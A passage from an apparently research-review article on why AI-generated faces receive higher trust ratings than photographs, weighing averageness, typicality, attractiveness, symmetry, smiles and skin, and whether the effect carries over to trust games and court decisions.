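The super-recognisers' instinct makes sense because hardly any real faces lie near the centre of face space. Psychologist Amy Dawel, one of Dunn's co-authors, calls the generated faces "unusually average" in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026).

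This support for Miller and colleagues is not fully independent. The two papers share four authors, and each used 200 white faces, half of them generated, matched for gender, posture and expression. They may well have used the same pictures.

Ivory and Nightingale measured face shape in all 1,200 pictures, which included people of four racial groups and faces from a diffusion model. On their scale, the average distance from the matching prototype was 0.053 for real faces, 0.046 for StyleGAN2 faces and 0.047 for Adobe Firefly faces. The generated faces were 11 to 13 per cent closer to the average than real ones, a difference of about 0.51 standard deviations for StyleGAN2 and 0.44 for Firefly.

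Their method slightly understates this difference because they measured each real face against a prototype made partly from that face. With 50 faces per prototype, this makes the real faces' distances about 2 per cent shorter than those of faces not used in the prototype. Correcting for this would raise the StyleGAN2 figure to about 0.6 standard deviations.

That is still only a third of the 1.8 standard deviations that Miller and colleagues found when they asked people. Race may explain part of the gap, since Miller and colleagues studied only white faces, which StyleGAN2 was trained on most. The two methods also measure different things. Landmarks shift with a smile or a turn of the head, while raters also see the skin, hair and lighting, any of which can make a picture look ordinary.

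### Two results that seem to point the other way

*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, June 2026) found that Firefly faces looked slightly more distinctive than real ones, the opposite of what Miller and colleagues had found. The study showed 172 young adults 20 Flickr portraits and 20 Firefly faces for 2.75 seconds each. Participants decided whether each face was real, then rated from 1 to 5 how much it would stand out in a crowd. Generated faces averaged 3.18 and real faces 3.05. The study also found no hyperrealism, as participants called about 74 per cent of the real faces real but only 43 per cent of the generated ones.

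The order of the questions may have affected the ratings. Participants had just decided whether the face was fake, and someone who had noticed oddly smooth skin might well say that the face would stand out. Miller and colleagues' raters had no reason to think about fakes. The difference of 0.13 points is also small for a comparison between two sets of 20 faces. If the average scores of individual faces had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, two random sets of 20 would often differ by 0.13 points or more.

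Still, the generated faces came from the same collection of Firefly pictures that Ivory and Nightingale found to be more average in shape. If the result holds up, a face can have nearly average proportions and strike people as unusual, presumably because of something that landmarks do not record.

The other awkward result is that people remembered generated faces better than real ones, although face space predicts that faces near the centre are easier to forget. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) tested 54 participants on 16 real and 16 generated faces, all white, with neutral expressions, shown in grey and cropped to an oval. Participants then saw pairs of faces and picked the one they had seen before. They were right 72.9 per cent of the time when the familiar face was generated and 66.6 per cent when it was real.

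The results for each type of pair change the picture:

| Face seen before | New face beside it | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 74.8% |
| Generated | Generated | 65.5% |
| Generated | Real | 79.8% |
| Real | Generated | 58.2% |

When both faces were of the same kind, people did worse with generated faces, as face space predicts. The advantage for generated faces came entirely from the mixed pairs, in which people tended to choose the generated face whether or not they had seen it. They chose it about 61 per cent of the time, although it was correct in only half of the pairs. Sulimani and colleagues suggest that generated faces resemble one another, so people easily mistake a new one for one they saw earlier. On this reading, the study is better evidence that generated faces feel familiar than that they are memorable, which agrees with Miller and colleagues.

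StyleGAN2 faces are probably more average than real faces on all of these measures. The evidence for Firefly faces is mixed, since their shapes are more average but they may not look more typical.

### Do people trust average faces more?

For a long time, psychologists studied typicality mainly as a source of beauty. In *What Is Typical Is Good* (2015), Carmel Sofer and colleagues turned to trust. They made a series of faces that ran through a typical face towards a very attractive one, and asked people to judge each face for attractiveness and trustworthiness. Attractiveness kept rising beyond the typical face, but trustworthiness peaked around it and then fell. This separates attractiveness from trustworthiness, which go together in most sets of photographs.

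*A Face to Love or Trust* describes a similar split, in which the most attractive faces, blends of many women's faces, ranked low for trustworthiness. It also quotes the explanation Sofer and colleagues favour, that typical faces feel familiar, and people like familiar faces more and judge them safer. A comment in PsyPost's *People trust typical-looking faces most* (2014) adds that typicality tends to indicate "familiarity and cultural affiliation".

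If familiarity explains the higher ratings, the face people trust most should depend on where they live. In *For Your Local Eyes Only* (2017), participants in Japan and Israel judged faces that ranged from a typical Japanese face to a typical Israeli one. Both groups found their own culture's typical face more trustworthy than the other's. In a second study, each group saw faces that ranged from unattractive to attractive, with the typical face in the middle. Trust peaked around the typical face when participants judged faces from their own culture, but they also relied on attractiveness when judging faces from the other culture, the Japanese participants more than the Israeli ones.

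This complicates any general claim that generators make faces look trustworthy by making them average. StyleGAN2 was trained on Flickr portraits of mostly white people, so its average face should be familiar to raters who usually see a similar mix of faces, but perhaps not to others. The gap should therefore vary with the rater's background as well as with the race of the face. Testing this with the Lancaster ratings would require separating the raters by background.

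People also seem to learn what counts as an average face. *Statistical learning shapes face evaluation* reports four experiments in which people judged faces more negatively the further they were from an average learned from experience. This suggests distance from the average matters in itself, apart from any other quality that ordinary-looking faces share. As people see more generated faces online, their sense of an average face might also shift towards those faces.

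Other researchers have tried to derive the preference from a principle of efficient coding. *From likely to likable* (2020) starts from Claude Shannon's result that an efficient code gives common messages short descriptions and rare ones long descriptions. If the brain stores faces in that way, typical faces take less effort to represent, and the researchers propose that this is why people like them. They define typicality as the logarithm of a face's probability. In the simplest case, where features vary independently along bell curves, this is

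log p = constant − ½ (z₁² + z₂² + … + zₙ²)

where each z is the number of standard deviations by which one feature departs from the average. Typicality in this sense falls with the square of the distance from the centre. The researchers found that ratings of trustworthiness rose in a straight line with log p, and so did ratings of attractiveness, dominance and overall positivity.

Because the deviation is squared, a small move towards the centre raises log p much more for an unusual face than for an ordinary one. Moving from three standard deviations to two on a single feature raises log p by 2.5, while moving from one to zero raises it by only 0.5. A generator therefore raises log p more by leaving out unusual faces than by making ordinary faces more average.

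Dominance ratings rose along with trustworthiness ratings, although Oosterhof and Todorov had found these two judgments to be largely separate. People may therefore like typical faces more in general and rate them higher on both traits as a result.

Evidence from anti-faces also supports the idea that trust depends on distance from the average. Faerber and colleagues found that volunteers gave celebrities they did not know the same trust ratings as those celebrities' anti-faces, which were equally far from the average. The average face received the highest rating of all. Among the other faces, volunteers trusted celebrities they recognised the most, even though these faces looked less typical to them. But people know other things about someone they recognise, so we can infer little about strangers from this result.

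### Where typicality stops helping

The most detailed study of how trust changes with distance from the average is *The Nonlinear and Gender-Related Relationships of Face Attractiveness and Typicality*, by Nan Li and Ning Liu. They blended 100 men's faces into an average, then made 14 versions of each of 20 of those faces. The versions ranged from an anti-face, which reverses the man's differences from the average, to a caricature, which exaggerates them, in steps of 25 per cent of the difference between the man and the average. Every version was perfectly symmetrical and had the average face's skin, so the faces differed only in other aspects of shape. Separate groups of about 40 people rated all the pictures for trustworthiness, attractiveness or typicality.

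Across all the men, trust peaked almost exactly at the average face, 4 per cent of the way towards the men's real faces. The peak was also at the average for the man whose own face people trusted least, but for the man whose own face they trusted most, it was 31 per cent of the way towards his real face. Some departures from the average therefore make a face look more trustworthy than the average does.

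Li and Liu then divided the pictures by trust rating. Typicality predicted trust better than attractiveness did among faces that scored below 5 on the seven-point scale. Attractiveness was the better predictor among faces that scored 5 or more, though neither predicted trust well in that group. Typicality seems to do more to keep a face from looking suspicious than to make it look especially trustworthy.

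In their published ratings of the 20 original faces, average typicality and trustworthiness correlate at about 0.94, compared with about 0.71 for attractiveness and trustworthiness. But these were symmetrical faces of young men with identical skin and neutral expressions, so little else varied. In ordinary photographs, smiles, lighting and grooming also influence trust, so the correlation must be weaker.

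Experimenters who morph faces also usually change them by far more than any generator appears to. Ivory and Nightingale found that generated faces were 11 to 13 per cent closer to the average, while Li and Liu's smallest step was about twice that, at 25 per cent of the distance. The morphing results show that averageness can affect trust, but they give little evidence of how much it does so for generated faces.

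### Both measurements on the same faces

Ivory and Nightingale had both trust ratings and averageness scores for the 1,200 pictures, so they could test the whole explanation on the faces that show the gap. They divided the faces by source, gender and race into 24 groups of 50 and estimated how trust changed with averageness in each group. The table shows how many points a face gained in trust, on the scale from 1 to 7, for each additional standard deviation of averageness. Asterisks mark slopes statistically distinguishable from zero.

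| Faces | Real | StyleGAN2 | Firefly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.23* | +0.22 | +0.25* |
| Black men | +0.38* | +0.40* | +0.43* |
| East Asian women | −0.01 | −0.02 | +0.09 |
| East Asian men | −0.21* | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| South Asian women | +0.13 | +0.37* | +0.29* |
| South Asian men | −0.14 | +0.48* | −0.01 |
| White women | +0.18 | +0.66* | +0.20 |
| White men | −0.04 | +0.24* | +0.17 |
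| Mean of the eight | +0.07 | +0.29 | +0.17 |

Trust rose reliably with averageness in 10 of the 24 groups and fell reliably in one. Chance alone would produce about one reliable result in 24 tests, so it does not explain the overall pattern. The relation may also be more consistent across groups than this count suggests. With only 50 faces in a group, the uncertainty on each slope is about 0.1 points, so a true slope much below 0.2 would usually go undetected. For example, the slope of +0.20 for white women generated by Firefly is not reliably different from zero, while the slope of +0.23 for real Black women is.

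Race seems to affect the slopes more than chance would suggest. The slopes for Black faces are positive in all six groups, averaging about 0.32 points, while those for East Asian faces average slightly below zero. It is unclear why averageness should help some groups and not others. Ivory and Nightingale suggest that human perception interacts with the way the generators work, but they call this explanation speculative. The raters' backgrounds could also contribute, since the Japanese and Israeli results show that the typical face people trust depends on which faces they know.

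For realism, the results were consistent across all 24 groups. Averageness did not change how accurately people judged whether a face was real. Super-recognisers, however, did use centrality. The difference may arise because they respond to something other than shape, or because ordinary participants do not use the cue at all.

### How much of the gap can averageness explain?

Ivory and Nightingale did not calculate how much of the trust-rating gap comes from averageness, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The arithmetic here is not theirs. StyleGAN2 faces are about 0.51 standard deviations more average than real ones, so the contribution is 0.51 multiplied by the slope. It is not obvious which slope to use. The one for real faces shows what a real face would gain by becoming more average, and the one for StyleGAN2 faces shows what a generated face would lose by becoming less so. Using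 both gives a range:

- StyleGAN2: 0.51 × 0.065 ≈ 0.03 points, and 0.51 × 0.29 ≈ 0.15 points, out of a gap of 0.33
- Firefly: 0.44 × 0.065 ≈ 0.03 points, and 0.44 × 0.17 ≈ 0.07 points, out of a gap of 0.67

Measured averageness would therefore explain between about a tenth and just under half of the StyleGAN2 gap, and at most about a ninth of the Firefly gap. Chance error in the slopes widens these ranges a little. Allowing two standard errors on the StyleGAN2 slope raises the upper estimate for StyleGAN2 to about 0.18 points.

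The low end of the StyleGAN2 range may be closer to the truth. Trust rises more than four times as steeply with averageness among StyleGAN2 faces as among real ones, and it is hard to see why averageness itself would affect the two so differently. Ivory and Nightingale attribute the difference partly to truncation, which pushes generated faces towards the average and so, they argue, into the region that viewers trust. But truncation explains only why the faces are average, not why each step towards the average should raise trust more than it does among real faces. A likelier reason is that StyleGAN2 draws its most average faces best. Small flaws in the unusual ones could lower their trust ratings even after the researchers had removed the obvious flaws, in which case the steeper slope would partly reflect image quality.

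Measurement error works in the opposite direction. A single photograph records facial shape imperfectly, because a smile, a tilted head or a nearby camera moves the landmarks. Random error of this kind flattens the slope without changing the average difference between real and generated faces. If half the variation in measured averageness were noise, the true contributions would be twice as large, about 0.07 to 0.30 points for StyleGAN2. The top of that range would nearly account for the StyleGAN2 gap, but most of the Firefly gap would remain unexplained.

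These calculations don't establish cause. Faces with average proportions may also be the ones photographed from the front, in good light and with a pleasant expression. Some of the apparent effect of averageness would then come from the photograph. The landmarks also leave out skin, hair and background, which Ivory and Nightingale list as a limitation.

### Could typicality do better than averageness?

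The estimate uses the smaller of the two differences between generated and real faces. StyleGAN2 faces are half a standard deviation more average in shape, but Miller and colleagues' raters found the white ones 1.8 standard deviations more typical. Using the larger difference could change the result substantially.

Suppose, as before, that the average trust scores of single faces have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If typicality and trust correlate at r among faces of the same kind, a typicality difference of 1.8 standard deviations accounts for 1.8 × 0.6 × r points of trust. An r of about 0.3 would therefore be enough to account for the whole 0.33-point gap. A correlation of 0.3 is far below the 0.94 in Li and Liu's simplified faces and could easily hold for ordinary photographs. So perceived typicality could, in principle, explain the whole StyleGAN2 gap, at least for white faces.

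Typicality ratings may reflect many of the other things that make people trust a picture. Someone asked whether a face would stand out in a crowd may be reacting to harsh lighting, an odd expression or bad skin, each of which could also lower the trust rating directly. A correlation of 0.3 might then show only that people dislike the same pictures on both scales. To rule this out, researchers would need typicality and trust ratings of the same faces from separate groups of people, with expression and image quality held constant. Ivory and Nightingale recommend comparing perceived averageness with measured averageness.

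Typicality explains Firefly's higher ratings no better than shape does. Firefly faces are no more average than StyleGAN2's, yet raters scored them 0.34 points higher for trustworthiness, so averageness cannot explain the difference. If Ivory and colleagues are right that Firefly faces look slightly more distinctive than photographs, typicality would lead us to expect people to trust them slightly less. Most of the 0.67-point gap must come from something else in the pictures, and the landmarks don't capture skin or lighting.

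## What do symmetry, attractiveness, smiles and image finish explain?

Measured averageness leaves most of the Firefly gap unexplained, and probably a good part of the StyleGAN2 gap too. Generated faces might also be more symmetrical, more attractive or friendlier in expression than real ones, or their pictures might have smoother skin and more flattering light. As with averageness, each property can help explain the gaps only if generated faces have more of it and it raises trust ratings. The evidence is circumstantial until someone measures the property and the trust ratings on the same pictures.

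### What predicts trust in photographs of real people

In *Which Facial Features Are Central in Impression Formation?* (2021), Jaeger and Jones tested how well 28 features of 597 real faces predicted trust ratings. The photographs came from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears a grey shirt and a neutral expression. About 44 people had rated each face on seven-point scales. Jaeger and Jones sorted the features into seven classes, fitted a separate model for each class to nine-tenths of the faces, and used it to predict the trust ratings of the remaining tenth. They repeated this with many random splits.

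| Features in the model | Variation in trust ratings explained |
|---|---|
| Resemblance to six emotional expressions | 53% |
| Attractiveness | 37% |
| Gender, race and age | 12% |
| Babyish features | 10% |
| Unusualness | 7% |
| Ratio of face width to height | 3% |
| 14 physical measurements, such as eye size and nose shape | 3% |

The sitters had neutral expressions, but raters saw hints of anger, happiness and other emotions in their faces, and those hints predicted trust better than anything else measured. That fits the idea that people read the features of a resting face as faint expressions. Symmetry was not among the 28 features studied.

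The shares add up to well over 100 per cent because the features overlap. Making a face look more like it is smiling, for instance, also changes how babyish it looks, and each model's share includes whatever the features have in common. For the same reason, adding the contributions of attractiveness, expression and typicality would not give a valid total for generated faces.

Their figures also give a rough estimate of how much trust scores change with each trait. The average trust scores of individual faces had a standard deviation of about 0.42 points. Attractiveness correlated with trust at about 0.60, so a face one standard deviation more attractive than another scored about 0.25 points higher. Unusualness, the database's closest measure to typicality, correlated with trust at only about 0.27, presumably negatively. At that rate, the large typicality difference that Miller and colleagues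 measured would account for about 0.2 of the 0.33 points in the StyleGAN2 gap.

### Symmetry

StyleGAN2 faces seem to look more symmetrical than real ones. In *Leveraging subjective ratings for deepfake face classification using machine learning* (del Real, Goetz and Neider, 2025), 418 participants judged 160 faces, half real and half generated by StyleGAN2, and rated the generated faces as more symmetrical, attractive and trustworthy. This is useful evidence for the trustworthiness gap because the Florida team shares no authors with the Lancaster studies. The conference abstract gives the direction of the differences but not their size.

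Participants also had to say which faces were generated. The more symmetrical and attractive a face looked, the more likely they were to call it generated, whether or not it was. Some may therefore have seen more symmetry in faces they already suspected were generated.

Whether symmetry raises trust is much less clear. *Trust in AI Agent*, a review of research on robot faces, reports that people rate symmetrical-looking faces as more trustworthy. But a face that looks symmetrical may also be attractive or well photographed, so a proper test has to change only symmetry. Dupuis's thesis, *A Behavioral Study of Face Symmetry and Trustworthiness*, was meant to measure how much symmetry contributes to trust, but technical difficulties prevented the collection of trust ratings, so it covers only attractiveness. Completed experiments that isolate the effect of symmetry on trust are hard to find.

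Some experiments have held symmetry constant. Li and Liu made all 20 of their faces perfectly symmetrical, but average trust scores still ranged from 2.03 to 4.93 on a seven-point scale, so a symmetrical face can look untrustworthy. Trust also still peaked close to the average face, so symmetry cannot explain the effect of averageness in that experiment. Zaidel, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and colleagues made pairs of faces from 38 photographs. One face in each pair combined the left half with its mirror image, and the other did the same with the right half. Viewers chose the more trustworthy face in each pair. Both faces were perfectly symmetrical, so something else must have guided any consistent choice. For the women's faces, the choices had more to do with attractiveness than with smiling.

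Symmetry could still make faces look more trustworthy indirectly, by making them more attractive, but that evidence is mixed too. In *Asymmetry and human facial attractiveness* (1995), raters found faces less attractive when they had been made more symmetrical without changing the average size of their features. *Further evidence that averageness and femininity, rather than symmetry and masculinity* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured these properties in face images and found that symmetry did not predict attractiveness. But some older experiments found that symmetry and averageness each contributed independently to attractiveness.

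The preference for symmetrical faces seems to depend heavily on how it is tested. People tend to prefer the more symmetrical of two versions of a face when they see them side by side. When they rate faces one at a time, the preference largely disappears, although faces that experimenters have made noticeably lopsided do score lower. *Assessing the roles of shape prototypicality and sexual dimorphism* (Leger, Dong and colleagues, 2023) similarly reports that effects of facial shape that look large when experimenters alter faces often shrink or vanish in unaltered photographs. The Lancaster raters saw screened faces one at a time, so symmetry probably adds little to the gap, but this inference comes from research on attractiveness, not trust.

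### How attractive are generated faces?

There is better evidence that generated faces are more attractive. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, by AJ Alvero and colleagues, audited 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026, collecting 51,300 faces. Each generator received the same plain requests, such as a Korean female pharmacist or a German male cook facing the camera, and none of them mentioned looks.

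The team then had 550 US adults rate the attractiveness of 760 of these faces and 614 photographs of real people from 1 to 7. They cropped every picture to an oval, so raters saw no hair, clothing or background. The photographs averaged 3.10. Two generators had only four pictures each in the sample, too few to judge. Faces from each of the other 23 averaged higher than the photographs, by margins from 0.34 points for Stable Diffusion 3 to 2.06 for OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Raters also preferred the generated faces within each of six racial and ethnic groups.

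Adobe Firefly was not in the audit. Alvero and colleagues also made a side comparison that is closely relevant to the trust results because it included StyleGAN2 and the Flickr photographs it was trained on. They used two programs built to predict human attractiveness ratings. Both scored StyleGAN2 faces moderately above the Flickr portraits, and faces from newer generators well above StyleGAN2's.

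Trust ratings follow the same order, with Firefly, the newer generator, rated highest, which averageness could not explain. The slope from the Chicago photographs, 0.25 points per standard deviation, can be used to estimate how much the difference in looks would raise trust. If trust scores vary more among everyday pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.6, the slope would be about 0.36.

| Generated faces | Attractiveness above Flickr portraits | Implied gain in trust | Observed gap |
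|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 0.39 to 0.45 standard deviations | 0.10 to 0.16 points | 0.33 points |
| Newer generators | 0.87 to 1.25 standard deviations | 0.22 to 0.45 points | 0.67 points (Firefly) |

On these assumptions, attractiveness would account for about a third to a half of the StyleGAN2 gap and a third to two-thirds of the Firefly gap. These estimates could be too high or too low. The two programs' scores agree only moderately with human ratings, and they did not reflect the advantage of three recent generators whose faces people found clearly more attractive. A third program, trained to label celebrity photographs, rated StyleGAN2 faces above the newer ones. The comparison included only 211 StyleGAN2 faces, and Firefly, which was not tested, may not resemble the average of the generators that were.

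In the audit, the attractiveness advantage of generated faces over photographs of the same race was 0.45 to 0.73 standard deviations larger for white faces than for Black faces, depending on the program. If attractiveness drives the gap in trust ratings, that gap should also be wider for white faces. The Lancaster ratings could be used to check this.

### Do good looks raise trust by themselves?

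The slope in that estimate is only a correlation between two averages. Treating it as a cause relies on the halo effect, the tendency to assume that good-looking people have other good qualities, such as kindness, intelligence or honesty. Li and Liu suggest that because people judge attractiveness faster than trustworthiness, and from briefer glimpses, they may use the easier judgment in place of the harder one. The correlation could also have arisen because each rater of the Chicago photographs scored the same faces on every trait, so a favourable reaction on one scale could have raised scores on the others. That cannot be the only reason, though, because Li and Liu used separate groups of raters for each trait and still found a strong correlation.

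Alvero and colleagues have some direct evidence that the attractiveness halo is weak. In their hiring experiment, job candidates with AI-generated faces scored 0.13 points higher on trustworthiness than candidates with real faces, although earlier raters had found the AI-generated faces 2.76 points more attractive. That is about 0.05 points of trust per point of attractiveness. At that rate, attractiveness would add only about 0.1 points of trust even for the generator with the largest attractiveness advantage in the audit.

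That figure is probably too low for a study in which people see only a face. Participants also saw the candidates' written qualifications, which gave them better grounds for judgement. In a separate test, people had labelled the generated faces AI-generated 79 per cent of the time. If participants in the hiring experiment also suspected the faces were generated, that could have reduced the halo effect.

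The most attractive faces are also not necessarily the most trusted. The clearest evidence comes from Carmel Sofer's experiments, in which trust peaked near the typical face while attractiveness kept rising, though PsyPost notes that the raters were all women. *A Face to Love or Trust* reports composite faces that were well liked but less trusted. This is little more than an anecdote, because only ten students sorted the portraits, five by how much they liked the face and five by whether they would buy a car from the person.

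If the split holds for generated faces, extra beauty should raise trust up to a point, then stop raising it or even lower it. A very handsome Midjourney face might then look no more trustworthy than a moderately handsome StyleGAN2 one. Li and Liu found that women relied on attractiveness more than men did when judging trustworthiness, so the mix of men and women among the raters could also change the size of the gap.

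del Real and colleagues collected attractiveness and trust ratings for the same real and generated faces, which is what a test of the halo explanation needs. They used the ratings to study how well people detect generated faces, and reported no analysis of whether the trust gap shrinks once attractiveness is equal.

### Why generators produce attractive faces

Part of the reason may be the way developers finish training an image generator. People rank several pictures made from the same prompt. A second network, called a reward model, learns from these rankings to predict how much people will like a new picture. Developers then adjust the generator so that its pictures get higher predicted scores. If people rank good-looking faces higher, the reward model will score them higher too, and the generator will produce more of them.

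Mannering and colleagues tested each step in this process. When participants ranked two genuine photographs, which presumably differed little in quality, they tended to place the more attractive face higher, even when told to judge only image quality. They also tended to prefer photographs of people who looked trustworthy, though the evidence for this was weaker. Preference training might therefore raise perceived trustworthiness directly, as well as by making faces more attractive.

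For the second link, the team edited 100 faces, changing one attribute at a time, such as nose shape, age or makeup, and recorded how the scores of different reward models changed. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores of four of the five models trained on human preferences, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.68. It was not among the strongest influences on the two comparison models, which were not trained on preferences. The fifth preference model, which was the least affected, was trained on data from people whose instructions stressed accuracy and fidelity over personal taste.

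The third link is the generator. When the team tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one of the reward models, its faces became more attractive with each round of training, and also younger and more often female. Steering a picture towards a higher reward could also override the prompt. Given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", another generator, PixArt-α, produced pictures that scored 0.15 for attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1 before steering and 0.87 after.

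The drift towards women's faces cannot explain the Lancaster gaps, because the sets of faces were balanced by gender. If Leger and colleagues are right, more feminine features within each gender would not explain much of the gaps either. In 100 unaltered photographs, they found no reliable relation between how masculine a face's shape was and how trustworthy it looked.

Preference training cannot fully explain why AI-generated faces are attractive. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Mannering and colleagues used as their untuned starting point, already scored more than a standard deviation above photographs in the audit. StyleGAN2 was trained only to imitate Flickr photographs, but its faces were moderately more attractive than those photographs. Truncation may be one reason, since blended faces tend to be attractive.

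### Smiles and resting expressions

Nightingale and Farid counted smiles on 262 of the real faces in their 2022 set (65.5 per cent) and 235 of the generated ones (58.8 per cent). If a smile adds about one point on the trust scale, this difference raised the real faces' average rating by 0.07 points relative to the generated faces'. Had both sets smiled equally often, the generated faces' lead would have been closer to 0.41 points than to 0.34.

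Counting smiles, however, misses differences between smiles and differences among faces that aren't smiling. Among the resting faces in the Chicago photographs, a face that looked one standard deviation friendlier than another, measured by the combination of six emotion ratings that best predicted trust, scored about 0.30 points higher for trust. StyleGAN2 faces would need to look about 1.1 standard deviations friendlier than real ones for this effect to produce the whole trust gap.

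Generated faces could smile less often than real ones and still look somewhat friendlier overall. Roughly two-thirds of the Flickr portraits in the 2022 set were smiling, so the generator's average face probably has a slight, pleasant smile. Truncation pulls faces towards that average, so it would tone down some broad grins, which lowers the count of smiles, and would also soften scowls and blank stares. This is speculation, but it would be easy to check by asking people how happy or angry each of the 800 faces looks. Ivory and Nightingale left happiness out of their model of the trust ratings and named it as one of the cues that could explain the remaining variation.

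Lancaster University's account does not include the number of diffusion faces that smile. Stock photographs are full of smiling people, so Firefly may well produce more smiles than Flickr users do. The 2026 experiment used the same 400 real faces, 65.5 per cent of them smiling, so even if every Firefly face smiled, the difference would be only 34.5 percentage points. For that difference to produce the 0.67-point gap, each smile would have to raise a face's rating by 1.9 points, more than three times the difference between women's and men's faces in 2022. If a smile adds one point, smiles explain at most about half of the gap, and less if some Firefly faces don't smile. Warmer or more natural smiles could add to this.

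### Skin, lighting and photographic style

Researchers have tested skin more directly than any other part of a picture's finish. In *Effects of facial skin pigmentation on social judgments in a Mexican population*, experimenters evened out the colour and texture of the skin in photographs of European Americans and the Me'Phaa, an indigenous people of Mexico. This raised the average trust rating of the lighter-skinned European American faces from 4.75 to 5.06, but did not reliably raise the ratings of the darker-skinned Me'Phaa faces. If smooth skin has the same effect in generated pictures, it should raise trust in the faces of some racial groups more than others.

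Alvero and colleagues found no such benefit in a hiring experiment. They smoothed and brightened real faces to match the one-tap setting of a popular photo-editing app, and participants trusted these no more than the originals. But the retouching was mild, adding 0.127 points to the faces' predicted attractiveness on a five-point scale, and a generator may change skin much more. There were also only eight faces.

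Smooth skin may also build trust by making faces more attractive. Li and Liu cite earlier work in which smooth skin affected attractiveness directly and trust only indirectly. Smooth skin would then be one reason generated faces look attractive, and adding the two effects together would count the same points twice.

Lighting and pose have been tested only crudely. Ivory and Nightingale tried adding sideways head turn, image brightness and image gradients to their model of the trust ratings. None of these improved the model significantly, which suggests that they matter little among these 1,200 pictures. However, pose could not vary much, since all the pictures were centred portraits. Brightness is also a poor measure of the quality of light, because a harsh flash and soft daylight from a window can produce equally bright pictures, though only the soft light flatters the sitter.

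The audit's comparison with studio portraits suggests that generated faces have advantages beyond flattering light. The Chicago portraits have a uniform background and a fixed camera distance, yet the generated faces scored 1.98 and 1.08 standard deviations higher on the two main attractiveness programs, which are larger margins than those over photographs in general. But the Chicago sitters were not smiling, and many of the generated people may have been, so expression could account for some of the difference.

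The remaining factor is the general look of a stock photograph, with good grooming, tidy clothes, a blurred background and a relaxed sitter who has posed before. Raters in the audit found generated faces more attractive even with hair, clothing and background cropped away, so the difference in attractiveness does not depend on those. Trust might depend on them, but nobody appears to have collected trust ratings for Firefly faces cropped in the same way, or for faces that Firefly made in the style of a casual phone snapshot. Photographic style may be the largest single source of the 0.67-point gap, but researchers have tested it the least.

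## Does the effect change behaviour, and does it survive disclosure?

Raters lose no money if they misjudge a face, so the gap in trust ratings between generated and real faces might not show up in decisions that have consequences. The raters also judged the faces without labels, and they might have answered differently if they had known which faces were generated.

### What a trustworthy face is worth in money

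People invest more in characters whose faces look trustworthy, at least when the faces differ a lot. In *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games*, 15 participants played 40 single-round trust games against 20 computer-generated characters. Each character appeared once with a trustworthy-looking face and once with an untrustworthy-looking one, both made with Oosterhof and Todorov's face model. Participants could invest up to 100 virtual pounds per round. On average, they invested 61.91 pounds in the trustworthy versions and 43.69 in the untrustworthy ones, and 13 of the 15 invested more in the trustworthy versions.

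The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few players. The published test statistic implies a standard error of about 5 pounds on the 18-pound difference, so the true difference could be from about 7 to 29 pounds.

A larger experiment found an effect in the same direction. In *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations*, participants met each partner only once and invested more with trustworthy-looking partners than with untrustworthy-looking ones. The average difference was about 1.1 times its standard deviation across people. If individual differences followed a bell curve, roughly 86 per cent of participants favoured the trustworthy-looking partners. Cognitive load, which leaves people less attention for the decision, did not change this preference.

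*The influence of perceived vocal traits on trusting behaviours* summarises such games and reports that attractive and smiling faces also receive higher first investments. Generated faces tend to be more attractive than photographed ones, so they might benefit too. The paper adds that the "partner" in these games is usually a computer program with a fixed generous or mean strategy. Giving that program a generated face would make the partner hardly more fictional.

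Both experiments predate StyleGAN2, and researchers usually pick faces from opposite ends of the trust scale, so the results are hard to apply to a gap of a third of a point. A rough conversion is possible, assuming the trustworthy and untrustworthy characters in the first experiment were two to three points apart on a seven-point scale and investment rises linearly with the rating. One rating point would then be worth 6 to 9 pounds out of 100, the 0.34-point StyleGAN2 gap 2 to 3 pounds, and the 0.67-point Firefly gap 4 to 6 pounds.

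Differences that small are easy to miss. The differences for the 15 individual players had a standard deviation of about 20 pounds. If players in a new game varied as much, an experimenter would need between 330 and 730 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the StyleGAN2 effect.

### When people know more than the face

In most real decisions, people know something about a stranger besides the face, and this can weaken the effect a great deal. In a second study by the researchers who ran the game with 20 characters, players also received information about their partners' past behaviour. Trustworthy-looking partners then attracted only about 6 per cent more money, compared with 42 per cent more when players saw only the face. Borrowers on the lending site who looked more trustworthy were more likely to get loans, although lenders on such sites can usually read about the loan as well.

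The most serious examples come from criminal courts. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Male Defendants' Attractiveness and Trustworthiness on Simulated Judicial Decisions*, cite research in which how trustworthy convicted murderers looked predicted whether courts had sentenced them to death or to life in prison. Volunteers who saw only the faces also proposed sentences that predicted the real ones, even though the juries had heard all the evidence. The original researchers concluded that attractiveness, facial maturity and Afrocentric features did not explain the result. It is still a correlation, and other differences between the defendants could have contributed.

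Yang and colleagues' own experiments gave mixed results. In the first, 311 Chinese students read about a man accused of cheating a woman out of 10,000 yuan by pretending to court her. Each student saw one of four photographs, combining high or low attractiveness with high or low trustworthiness. Looking trustworthy had no reliable effect on the punishment they chose. When both defendants looked untrustworthy, women were more likely to convict the attractive one than the unattractive one, but that estimate is very imprecise. The experiment also had only one photograph for each combination, so a peculiarity of a single face could have produced or hidden an effect. In the second experiment, which described a telecommunications fraud, facial trustworthiness did predict the punishment, partly because some faces evoked more disgust than others.

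Information about conduct does not always outweigh appearance by much. In the study by Alberts and Castel, faces lost 0.69 points when participants learned of a scam, about 7 per cent of the scale's range. The StyleGAN2 gap is only slightly smaller relative to its own scale. Forgetting probably weakened the effect of the scam, since participants had to keep 36 faces apart.

### Job applicants with generated faces

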